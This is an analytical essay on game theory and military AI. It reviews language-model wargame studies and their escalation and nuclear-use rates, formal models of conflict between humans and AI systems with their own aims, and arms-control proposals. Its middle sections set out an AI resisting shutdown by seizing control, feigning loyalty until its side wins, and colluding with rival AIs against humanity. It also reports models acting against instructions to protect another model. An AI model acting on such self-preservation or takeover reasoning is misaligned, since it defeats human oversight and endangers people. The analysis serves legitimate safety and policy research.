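One rule rewarded the first nuclear strike. Until someone had used a nuclear weapon, a threat against cities scored 350 points instead of 850. Suppose Alpha makes such a threat while Beta fights an all-out conventional war, which scores 100. The gap is 250 points before any nuclear use and 750 after a single tactical strike by either side, so the same threat then gains roughly three times as much territory. Payne reasonably introduced the rule to keep empty threats from winning games. The models weren't shown the scores or, as far as the published instructions show, told about the rule, but they could see how territory changed after each turn.

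The 2025 risk study gave models no such reward. Three of its scenarios were international crises in English, each with three options. Negotiating gained half a point for certain, matching the rival's move had a 50% chance of gaining one point, and escalating had a 25% chance of gaining two. All three were worth half a point on average, so escalating added risk without raising the expected gain. The models escalated once in 720 decisions. They took more risk when the text described a possible loss instead of a gain. In a maritime crisis, for example, the share that matched the rival rose from 45% to 75%.

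Payne suggests that the language of diplomacy leads models to act like responsible statesmen, and that earlier warnings about escalation were too simple. But nobody replied to the models' moves in this study, and each crisis ended after one decision. The result shows that models do not escalate for the sake of it, but it is much weaker evidence about how they would act in a long contest in which the more violent side gains ground. The result also varied with language. When Payne translated one scenario into French, the models escalated in 12 of 245 decisions, compared with none of 240 in English. According to Jensen and colleagues, who tested only in English, another researcher found that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese.

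Objectives cannot fully explain the models' behavior, because different models behave differently under the same rules. In one February tournament scenario with no deadline, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini threatened each other's cities within 16 turns.

Rivera's experiment offers stronger evidence that training matters. It included a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback. This version launched nuclear attacks in about 7% of its actions, or some 20 per simulation, while the finished GPT-4 launched none. Rivera's group suspected that models lean towards escalation because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. Panda and Reddie have since made a similar argument. Nobody has tested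 this explanation directly, which would require training otherwise identical models on different texts and having them play the same game.

### Instructions that reduce escalation

If the set-up can produce escalation, a different set-up might prevent it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to rerun the neutral scenario from Rivera's experiment. They tried two changes that need no technical skill: lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is, and adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

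| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model first writes about balancing its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model first writes about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a short summary of research on escalation had little effect, with a reduction of about 8%. Asking the model to write about de-escalation before choosing its actions worked best. It cut violent actions by more than 80% and eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred about six times across the ten unmodified simulations. Scores still rose over the two weeks in every version, but they ended about 40% lower with the lowest temperature or the de-escalation instruction.

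Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that some of the escalation in Rivera's set-up is easy to remove, at least with the one model they tested. But one model and ten runs of each version are a narrow basis for policy. A low temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is peaceful. Instructions can also backfire. Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. The first priority was to protect American lives, and that may have influenced the model more.

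The experiment also did not test how a state with the calming instruction fares against a rival without it, because all eight states received it. The researchers did not measure whether the states achieved their goals, either. In the February tournament, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when it showed restraint, because its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. A government might accept that risk to avoid a nuclear war, but it would want to know about it before adding the 50-word instruction. If each state could do better by deleting the instruction, they would face another prisoner's dilemma.

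### How far a simulated crisis resembles a real one

The nuclear figures in these studies look more contradictory than they are because they use different units. Rivera's are shares of actions, the benchmark's are shares of answers, and the tournament's are shares of games. A small risk per decision adds up over a game, and the games with deadlines lasted 11 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, its chance of using them at least once in 11 turns would be 1 − 0.98<sup>11</sup>, or about 20%.

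That accounts for only part of the difference. GPT-5.2 took part in both of the large 2026 studies. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to the benchmark, but in the tournament it reached the level of tactical use in all eight of its games with deadlines. The model was the same, so most of the remaining difference must come from features of the setting, such as an opponent that fights back, a score and a deadline.

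The menu of options also affects what the models choose. Four of the benchmark's five options on escalation are threats or uses of force. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "none of the above" as an extra choice, the models chose it in 19% of answers on escalation and 58% of those on arms control. In those answers, they usually combined existing options or attached conditions, for example by offering to cooperate if the other side did. Such conditional offers are a large part of real diplomacy, and a fixed menu leaves most of them out.

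None of the 2026 studies had people play the same scenarios, so the tournament's models may have been more warlike than human players would have been, or the rules may have pushed any player towards war. League and Dawson point out that wargames give people a strong bias towards action. Lamparth's comparison with experts is the best available check, but it had no nuclear options and used now-obsolete models. Newer models have also replaced those in the tournament, as Payne expected.

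A model may also treat a fictional crisis as fiction. Rivera's group told its models that their actions would have real consequences, but calling the states Red and Purple made that hard to believe. In a purely mathematical version of the 2025 risk study, OpenAI's o3 mentioned prospect theory, the psychological theory that Payne was testing, in its working. A model that recognises an exercise might take more risks than it would in a real crisis because nobody will die, or fewer because its behaviour is being assessed.

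Comparisons within a single experiment are more likely to carry over to real crises than the rates themselves. A 95% rate of nuclear use in an experiment is not a reason to expect that 95% of real crises between machines would go nuclear. It is much more believable that a model's advice would change with its objective, the time left and the language of the question, because researchers have seen such changes in several models and settings. The variation between a model's repeated answers to the same question comes from the software and does not depend on whether the scenario is realistic, although the answers of a finished military system with its own instructions and data might vary more or less.

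Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the exact system that an organisation plans to use, but repeating the same questions many times would not be enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the escalation prompts almost 30,000 times and never recommended nuclear use. If those answers were independent, they would imply a true rate below about one in 10,000 for questions of that kind. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 12 of its 14 games in the tournament. The newer version may be more restrained, but another 30,000 answers to the same questions could not show how it would play that game.

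## An AI system with aims of its own

In the wargames with language models, researchers gave each model a state to lead and told it the state's goals. An independent AI player would have its own payoffs. Nobody has observed such a player in a war, so the evidence consists of formal models and informal arguments. Most of these concern artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do.

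### Why bargaining might fail

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and are roughly as capable as humans. In the model, war destroys a share d of the disputed prize. If the AI would win with probability p, it expects p(1 − d) from a war and humans expect (1 − p)(1 − d). With even odds and a fifth of the prize destroyed, each side expects 0.4 from war, so the AI's share in the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

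That range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Goldstein gives several reasons why an AI system's military strength is hard to judge. Nobody knows how to convert a test score into odds of victory. The fighting might be over computer networks instead of territory, with no earlier war to learn from. Biological weapons may not harm software. Developers cannot read a system's plans from its inner workings, and the system may behave differently outside its training conditions.

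Goldstein acknowledges that two sides that are equally unsure can still agree on the odds, so he adds reasons to expect disagreement. An AI system may analyse the same data differently from people. Leaders who think of AI as a docile servant may take their own victory for granted. Both sides also gain by bluffing, and a bluff is harder to detect when neither side knows what the other can do.

The disagreement has to be large, though. If war destroys a share d of the prize, the bargaining range is empty only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1/(1 − d), which is 1.25 when war destroys a fifth of the prize. In that case, even if humans are certain they would win, a deal is still possible unless the AI puts its own chance above 25%. If war would destroy half the prize or more, the estimates would have to add up to more than 2, which is impossible. The argument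 is therefore strongest when both sides expect war to destroy little, for example because humans think they can simply switch the system off. Different ways of reading the evidence could also make both sides too pessimistic, which would widen the bargaining range.

Goldstein's second cause of war is a shift in power. Suppose humans and an AI compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two rounds. A war destroys a fifth of the value at stake, and a war in the first round settles both rounds. If the AI would win now with probability 0.1, humans expect 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 from fighting at once. If they wait, they can get at most the whole prize in the first round plus what they would expect from a war in the second. If the AI's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 by then, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.08, so humans attack immediately. If it will rise only to 0.4, which is below the break-even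 point of 0.45, waiting is worth up to 1.48 and a deal is possible.

Goldstein expects large shifts in power because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and increasingly help to build better AI. Sudden gains are the most dangerous, since Fearon showed in later work that rational states may be able to bargain peacefully through a gradual change. Some disputes would also be about power itself. If the AI accepts an off switch, or humans let it improve itself, the concession changes each side's chances of winning a later conflict, as in the dispute over the Golan Heights.

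This part of the argument is convincing if humans cannot slow the AI's growth. But humans supply AI systems with electricity and computer chips, which a state does not usually do for a rising rival, so they could limit the shift in power without a war. Goldstein recommends that they cap increases in AI capability. A cap would be hard to keep if companies and governments were racing each other, or if they could not check that everyone was observing it.

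His remaining cause is a lack of focal points, the conspicuous lines that enemies can both recognise without discussing them. Schelling's examples include coastlines and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one wages total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, restraint is better for a side only if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to wage total war. Familiar lines might not give each side that confidence when one of them is an AI. The AI may have no civilians whom humans could spare in return for the safety of their own, and its data centres may stand inside human cities.

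The lack of focal points better explains why a war would escalate than why it would start. The prospect of total war could even make a bargain easier to reach, because a larger d widens the bargaining range. Goldstein also suggests ways to create new focal points, such as publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster, or giving AI systems a territory like Antarctica.

### A game of attacking or ignoring

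*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from a simpler game, in which humanity and an AI each decide whether to attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes switching the AI off or retraining it. The table gives humanity's payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity attacks | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
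| Humanity ignores | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

An AI system and its developer face a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Salib and Goldstein attribute the payoffs to current law, which treats an AI system as its developer's property. A company whose AI system shares 40% of its goals would prefer one that shares 80%, but the existing system cannot achieve its own goals if the company replaces it.

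Threatening to punish the AI adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. Humans cannot credibly promise to respect a right not to be shut down as AI grows more powerful, and such a right mostly transfers value from one side to the other. A transfer cannot secure peace in this game, because peace is worth 6,000 in total and each side needs at least 5,000 to prefer it to attacking.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract to keep the peace would be useless, because after a successful attack there would be nobody left to sue. But ordinary trade creates value that a war would destroy. If future trade adds T to each side's payoff from peace, peace becomes an equilibrium once T reaches 2,000.

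Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that ignores an attacker gets nothing. The remedy turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and its success depends on how much trade is worth. Ignoring the other side is better only if the chance of an attack is below 50% when T is 3,000, or below about 94% when T is 17,000. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains to be astronomical, which would raise the threshold further.

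Those gains require humans to have something to trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI that is better than people at everything might leave some tasks to them, because its own time would be worth more elsewhere. This shows that trade could benefit both sides, but not that an AI would gain more from trade than from seizing people's land, energy and computers. Trade could also strengthen the AI. In one of their examples, humans provide computing power in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer. Computing power can make an AI stronger, so a long series of such deals might produce the shift in power that makes humans want to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that conflict could still arise in many ways.

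### Which humans the AI faces

No single decision-maker acts for humanity. The game can be extended by putting a company or a government in humanity's place and varying how much the two sides depend on each other. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| Human player | Peace (each side) | Human side attacks alone | AI attacks alone | Both attack (human side; AI) | Is peace an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
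| Humanity, few ties to the AI | 3,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000; 1,000 | No |
| Humanity, moderate ties | 3,500 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 500; 500 | No |
| Humanity, deep ties | 4,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 500; 500 | Yes |
| Developer, soon after launch | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500; 200 | Yes |
| Developer, later | 4,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 800; 800 | No |
| National government | 3,500 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,000; 700 | Yes |

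The two columns for a lone attack show the attacker's payoff. With moderate ties, humans would keep the peace if they could rely on the AI to do the same, but the AI still gains by attacking, which is enough to rule out peace. A new AI system depends on its developer's computers and engineers, so it would lose most of what it needs by attacking. That restraint disappears once it has other sources of support. The developer also has reason to be cautious, because destroying its best system could let a rival take over the market.

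The government's game also has an equilibrium in which each side attacks about 77% of the time. This figure is the break-even point, not a forecast of likely war. Each side does better to hold back as long as it thinks the other's chance of attacking is below 77%, so peace can last even when both sides are very suspicious.

More moderate options help, but they do not remove the danger. In one version of the game, the government can offer the AI guaranteed computing power and a limited political voice under safeguards, and the AI can make itself damaging to remove instead of attacking. If both take these options, each gets a payoff of 4,800, the highest available to either. Mutual attack, which gives each side 500, is still an equilibrium because neither side gains by being the only one to stop.

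All of these games have two players, so they leave out the possibility that an AI sides with its developer against the government, or with one government against another, as the autonomous force could in the earlier example of three powers dividing a prize.

### How the risk of shutdown affects peace

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates an AI's temptation to attack instead of assuming it. The AI earns a reward r in each period that it operates. It values a reward one period later at γ times as much, where γ is below 1. While humans remain in control, they shut it down with probability s in each period. If it never resists, its expected total is

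V<sub>peace</sub> = r/(1 − γ(1 − s)).

It can also seize control at a one-off cost C. It then earns nothing in the first period, but faces no risk of shutdown afterwards:

V<sub>fight</sub> = −C + γr/(1 − γ).

The confrontation incentive, Δ, is V<sub>fight</sub> − V<sub>peace</sub>. With a reward of r = 1 per period, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period, V<sub>peace</sub> is about 50.25 and V<sub>fight</sub> is 99 − C, where C is the AI's loss from seizing control. The AI gains by seizing control if C is less than about 48.75, or almost 49 periods' worth of reward.

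Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | Humans: high; AI: V<sub>peace</sub> | Humans: very low; AI: V<sub>fight</sub> |
| Humans shut it down first | Humans: moderate; AI: 0 | Both low |

Humans prefer to trust the AI if it cooperates. If humans trust it, the AI compares V<sub>peace</sub> with V<sub>fight</sub>, so peace is not an equilibrium when Δ is above zero. Saklakov also rules out peace when Δ is exactly zero, arguing that humans would not trust an indifferent AI. By the usual definition, however, peace is still an equilibrium in that case, because the AI gains nothing by switching. When Δ is negative, peace is possible but not guaranteed, because mutual conflict is also an equilibrium if the AI expects a shutdown and would get more than zero by resisting.

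A more serious weakness of the calculation is that V<sub>peace</sub> includes the risk of shutdown even when humans have chosen to trust the AI. If trust meant that they would never shut it down, s would be zero and Δ would equal −C − r, which is always negative, so the AI would have no reason to fight, however patient it was. In this model, the AI is tempted to fight only because humans might change their minds. With γ at 0.99 and C at 10, a shutdown risk of about 0.125% per period is enough to tempt it. The central difficulty is again commitment, since humans can hardly promise that no future government or company will ever shut the AI down.

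Saklakov also assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds. Suppose instead that failure leaves the AI with nothing and C is only 1. In the example with a 1% shutdown risk, the AI would need a chance of success above about 52% for fighting to be worthwhile. Keeping its chance below that level could preserve peace even if the AI's goals conflicted with people's.

### Rival states and rival AI systems

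An AI system would probably also have to deal with other AI systems and their owners. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that this would push almost any ambitious system, even one with benevolent aims, to seek military power. If its goals extend over the whole Earth, others can obstruct them. Its possible enemies include states, teams working on other AI systems, those systems, and its own owners, who can turn it off. Weapons would help it defeat these rivals or bargain with them.

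The amount of violence would depend on the number of rivals and how fast each improved. A system that pulled far ahead might disarm everyone else with little open fighting. If progress were slower, several systems of similar strength could appear, and Turchin and Denkenberger expect them to invest more in destructive weapons. Rivals could also appear almost together: if 1,000 teams each succeeded at a random moment in the same year, the first two successes would be less than nine hours apart on average. They note, however, that most existing teams work on narrower kinds of AI.

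They expect an AI that cooperates with its owners to have an early advantage over one that must first escape from them. The strongest system might therefore come from a military project and behave as a loyal delegate until its side had won. Its obedience up to that point would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards.

The argument depends on the system having goals without limits in space or time. World power would be of little use to a system designed to run one port for a year. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that systems that don't seek world power will lose to those that do. That is plausible if the winner can take everything, but less so if states can stop a system that starts to arm, and a visible build-up would give them a reason to try.

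In one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about an AI race between the United States and China, the two governments use AI to negotiate a peace agreement in 2029. But the real bargain is between their superintelligent systems, which have aims of their own. The deal produces a shared system called Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted values of both systems. In 2030 it releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone.

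The scenario illustrates how two AI systems might solve a commitment problem at humanity's expense, but it is a story and provides no evidence about how likely this is. If one jointly built system replaces both, neither has to trust the other to keep a promise later. But each must still be sure that the other has not hidden something in the shared design. States whose programs read each other's code face the same difficulty. More competitors could make such a deal harder to reach. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a version of the race in which two American companies are only a month behind the leader.

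In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to intervene before anyone builds a superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. A state that controlled one could dominate its rivals, and if it lost control, the AI might threaten everyone. Rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres.

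Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They think it already exists, because data centres are exposed to attack. Data centres above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and underground ones could take three to five times as long to build. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate and build data centres far from cities.

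In reply, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the argument into three claims, with China as the state that feels threatened. The first is that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which Delaney considers about 70% likely. The second is that China would then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%), and the third is that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war (60%). Multiplying these personal estimates gives about 25%. Raising or lowering each by ten percentage points would change the result to 39% or 15%, but even 39% is far too low to call this outcome the default.

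The second claim is weak partly because AI projects grow gradually, with no obvious moment to attack. Delaney notes that vague limits can still deter. Russia, for example, does not know exactly when NATO would shoot down one of its jets. China might also hold back because it hopes to catch up by stealing the American system, or because it fears that bombing American soil would start a nuclear war. Cyberattacks are much less risky and already common. But the attacks China would be most willing to make may also be the easiest for a determined American project to survive.

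If an AI had aims of its own, threats of sabotage could also affect its choices. In Saklakov's model, they would raise s, the chance of shutdown, and so make seizing control more attractive to the AI. They might just as well give it a reason to side with its owners against the state making the threats. Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy works best if it stops a project before the AI can act on either incentive.

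### Whether such a player could exist

All these models assume that the AI has stable aims. Saklakov relies on a theorem showing that, in certain simplified settings, the best plan for most possible goals avoids shutdown. The theorem covers perfect planners with randomly drawn goals, but real AI systems are far from perfect planners, and developers choose how to train them. A language model that recommends different actions when asked the same question twice may not have aims consistent enough to fit the theory.

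Recent incidents show that an AI system can break instructions without pursuing a strategy. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes the company as saying it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models seem to have been trying to complete a hacking exercise under a false belief about the target, so these incidents are weak evidence of a hidden aim. Anthropic has also published case studies that come closer to showing one, in which a model acted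 against a user's instructions to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human coworker. But these separate cases do not show a model persistently pursuing one aim, as an independent player would.

An AI might also consist of many copies with no common leadership. Goldstein argues that the copies could still coordinate by voting online, pooling digital money and punishing defectors with cyberattacks, or could fight a guerrilla war without any government. Disunity would weaken them but also make peace harder to negotiate, because no copy could promise that the others would keep a deal. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an AI that improves itself by building a more capable successor has to make sure the successor shares its goals, just as humans do with the first AI. An AI that could not ensure this would have a reason to improve itself more slowly.

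Bargaining matters most when neither side is overwhelmingly stronger. Suppose an AI would win a war with probability 0.99 and lose only 0.001 of the prize's value by fighting. War is then worth 0.989 to it, so even a deal that gave it the whole prize would gain it just 0.011. If monitoring humans' compliance used up more than that, the AI would rather fight. Likewise, humans would gain little from a deal with a weak AI that they could switch off with almost no loss. Goldstein limits his analysis to the range between these extremes, which he considers wide. A system that improved fast enough could still pass through that range before people realised there was an agent to bargain with.

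## Agreements, messages and human decisions that support restraint

Many of the games discussed so far end after one choice. Rival armed forces usually meet again, and a state that expects further meetings has more to lose by attacking, which can be enough to sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma. But when restraint depends on this expectation, one accident misread as deliberate can end a peace that both sides want. Several current proposals on military AI aim to reduce that danger.

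### Peace that rests on a threat

Suppose states A and B play a prisoner's dilemma in every period, with no known end. In each period, a state gets 3 for attacking alone, 2 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual attack, and 0 for holding back while the other attacks. Each state multiplies a payoff t periods away by δᵗ, where δ is between 0 and 1. Both follow the rule of holding back until either state attacks, then attacking forever.

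Lasting peace is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). A state that attacks now gets 3 in this period and 1 in every later one, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Peace is at least as good if δ is 0.5 or more. An attacker gains one point now but loses one point in every later period, and those losses deter any state that cares enough about the future.

Now suppose both states use autonomous systems, and in each period there is a probability e that one state's system has an accident that the rival mistakes for an attack. The accident does no damage, but it triggers permanent retaliation because the state that caused it expects an attack and would only lose by holding back.

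Compared with permanent war, each period of peace is worth one extra point, and peace survives into the next period with probability 1 − e. Peace is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ(1 − e)) more than permanent war. A surprise attack is worth 2 more, since the attacker gets 3 instead of 1, once. Restraint is an equilibrium if the first figure is at least as large as the second, which gives

δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − e).

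At e = 0.2 the patience threshold is 0.625, and above e = 0.5 no amount of patience is enough. Even when both states are patient and neither wants a war, peace lasts only 1/e periods on average, which is five periods at e = 0.2.

A more forgiving rule is to retaliate for a fixed number of periods and then return to restraint. The table shows the effect of this rule when e is 0.2.

| Response to an apparent attack | Smallest δ that supports restraint | Share of periods at peace in the long run |
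|---|---|---|
| Attack forever | 0.625 | 0% |
| Attack for three periods | About 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Attack for two periods | About 0.88 | 71% |
| Attack for one period | None is high enough | – |

Shorter retaliation limits the damage from accidents, but it also lightens the punishment for a deliberate attack, so it deters only states that care a great deal about the future. A leader who expects to lose power within months may not care enough to be deterred. This reasoning also depends on both sides agreeing on when the retaliation is over. If they don't, each may mistake the other's last blow for a new attack.

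### Telling an accident from an attack

Better information can avoid this trade-off. Suppose a hotline lets states recognise half of all accidents, so that e falls from 0.2 to 0.1. With permanent retaliation, peace then lasts ten periods on average and the threshold drops to about 0.56. If states instead believe half of all excuses, true or false, peace still lasts ten periods on average, but a deliberate attacker also escapes punishment half the time, and the threshold rises to about 0.77. A hotline is therefore most useful when a state can support its claim that something was an accident.

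In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) cite policy scholar Chris Meserole's warning that a state would struggle to calm a crisis once a rival had mistaken the state's AI accident for aggression. They add that the state may be unable to explain convincingly why the system failed or to guarantee that it won't fail again. In Payne's nuclear games, the models never disclosed accidents to their opponents.

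The most detailed proposal for dealing with such incidents borrows from the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, arranged ways to announce naval movements, and agreed to consult regularly. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, outlines an equivalent for autonomous systems, mainly in the air and at sea. States would give notice of deployments in disputed areas, agree on rules of the road for their machines, and perhaps open a military hotline.

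Such an agreement would change what states know and, if they obeyed it, the moves available to them. For example, a rule could allow an autonomous ship to fire only after someone fires at it. Rivals can't inspect the ship's code, but they can see whether it shoots first. However, the agreement would barely change the payoffs, and a rule that endangers the weapon may not last. In the First World War, submarines had to surface to comply with the old law on capturing merchant ships. This exposed them to attack and led to unrestricted submarine warfare. The United States and China have agreements on air and sea encounters from 1998 and 2014, but CNAS notes that incidents continued.

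Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, still describes an autonomous incidents agreement as a goal for negotiations, and says its model, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, reduced risk only mildly. The closest equivalent in late 2026 is a channel for AI incidents that the US and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that negotiators had proposed before the summit that each side warn the other when an autonomous system did something that could look like an attack.

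The channel's scope is unclear. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. His example of a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites, which is very different from a military incident such as a drone firing on a ship. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a separate military hotline, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

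### Promises to keep people in charge

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). In game terms, a state that keeps to this statement gives up one available move, which is letting a machine launch nuclear weapons on its own. But the statement includes no penalty for breaking the promise, so it isn't a commitment in the strict sense and doesn't change the payoffs.

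An agreement on human control can still be useful between states that gain little from automating. CNAS points out that a state that wants human control for its own reasons doesn't need to verify its rival's compliance before adopting it. Such a state may find the rival's statement mildly reassuring. But a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want an automated response like the one Perimeter partly provided, so it may refuse to sign, or sign and cheat.

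The 2024 principle has survived a change of US president and may have grown broader. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments also have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much human participation is enough. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both countries could use the same words for quite different amounts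 of autonomy.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks that month but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the US State Department published in February 2023, is a non-binding set of norms with sixty endorsers by Horowitz's count. It supports restraint mainly by reducing the number of accidents that anyone could misread, if it leads governments to test their systems more carefully. Better testing also carries a military risk, because a rival that learns to make its weapons safer may also make them more effective.

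Governments appear less willing to support agreements as the commitments become more specific. *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) reports that at a separate summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, and the United States and China both declined. An adviser to the process said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even though the declaration was not binding.

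### Why a limit is hard to verify

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters at that summit that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves while adversaries advance quickly. The payoffs above apply to a limit on autonomous weapons if "attack" is replaced with "build without limit".

Repeated play can support the limit, but only if each side finds out when the other cheats. Without accidents, a side whose cheating stays hidden for k periods collects 3 points in each of them before the other retaliates, and the limit holds only if δ<sup>k</sup> is at least 0.5. This requires a δ of at least 0.5 if cheating is discovered after one period, about 0.84 if it takes four, and about 0.93 if it takes ten.

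Missile inspectors have something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It prohibited Moscow's SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads.

No comparable instrument exists for an AI system. A drone that waits for human approval may be physically identical to one that doesn't, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Fujimoto and Benz argue that even with full access to the model, current methods of tracing how a neural network works can't give evidence that all experts would accept. States would also have to agree on which capabilities to prohibit and how much of their code, training data and records to show a rival. One alternative is to limit the computing power that goes into military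 AI, because computing power is easier to measure. Fujimoto and Benz suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military systems than in general ones.

Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control. They also claim that no agreement would be enforceable if states relied on today's language models, which have deceived and escalated in simulations. This claim is too strong, because an agreement can restrict what a weapon visibly does, or where it may operate, without anyone knowing how the model inside it reasons. They argue more convincingly for more technical research than for the idea that it would bring about agreements. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, even though warheads are much easier to count than programs. Fujimoto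 and Benz acknowledge the political obstacles and the objection that inspections can expose weaknesses to an enemy, and they recommend caution and continued talks in the meantime.

There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, the countries in a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years working out an "instrument", but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most of the countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed this, and that the conference chose the word "develop" after objections to "negotiate".

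### Trying the remedies on language models

If delegate systems make some of these choices, it matters whether they respond to agreements and messages as theory predicts. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 short scenarios. A language model wrote the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks, fitting each to one of six simple games, then screened them for realism and correct structure. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival faces the same choice. Each model played against itself once per scenario, and the researchers counted how often it reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

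The overall rate was 61%. It varied a great deal from game to game and even more between models.

| Game | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | Claude Opus 4.5, 98% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 2% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B, 85% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 20% |
| Chicken | 77% | Claude Opus 4.5, 92% | Qwen3 8B, 36% |

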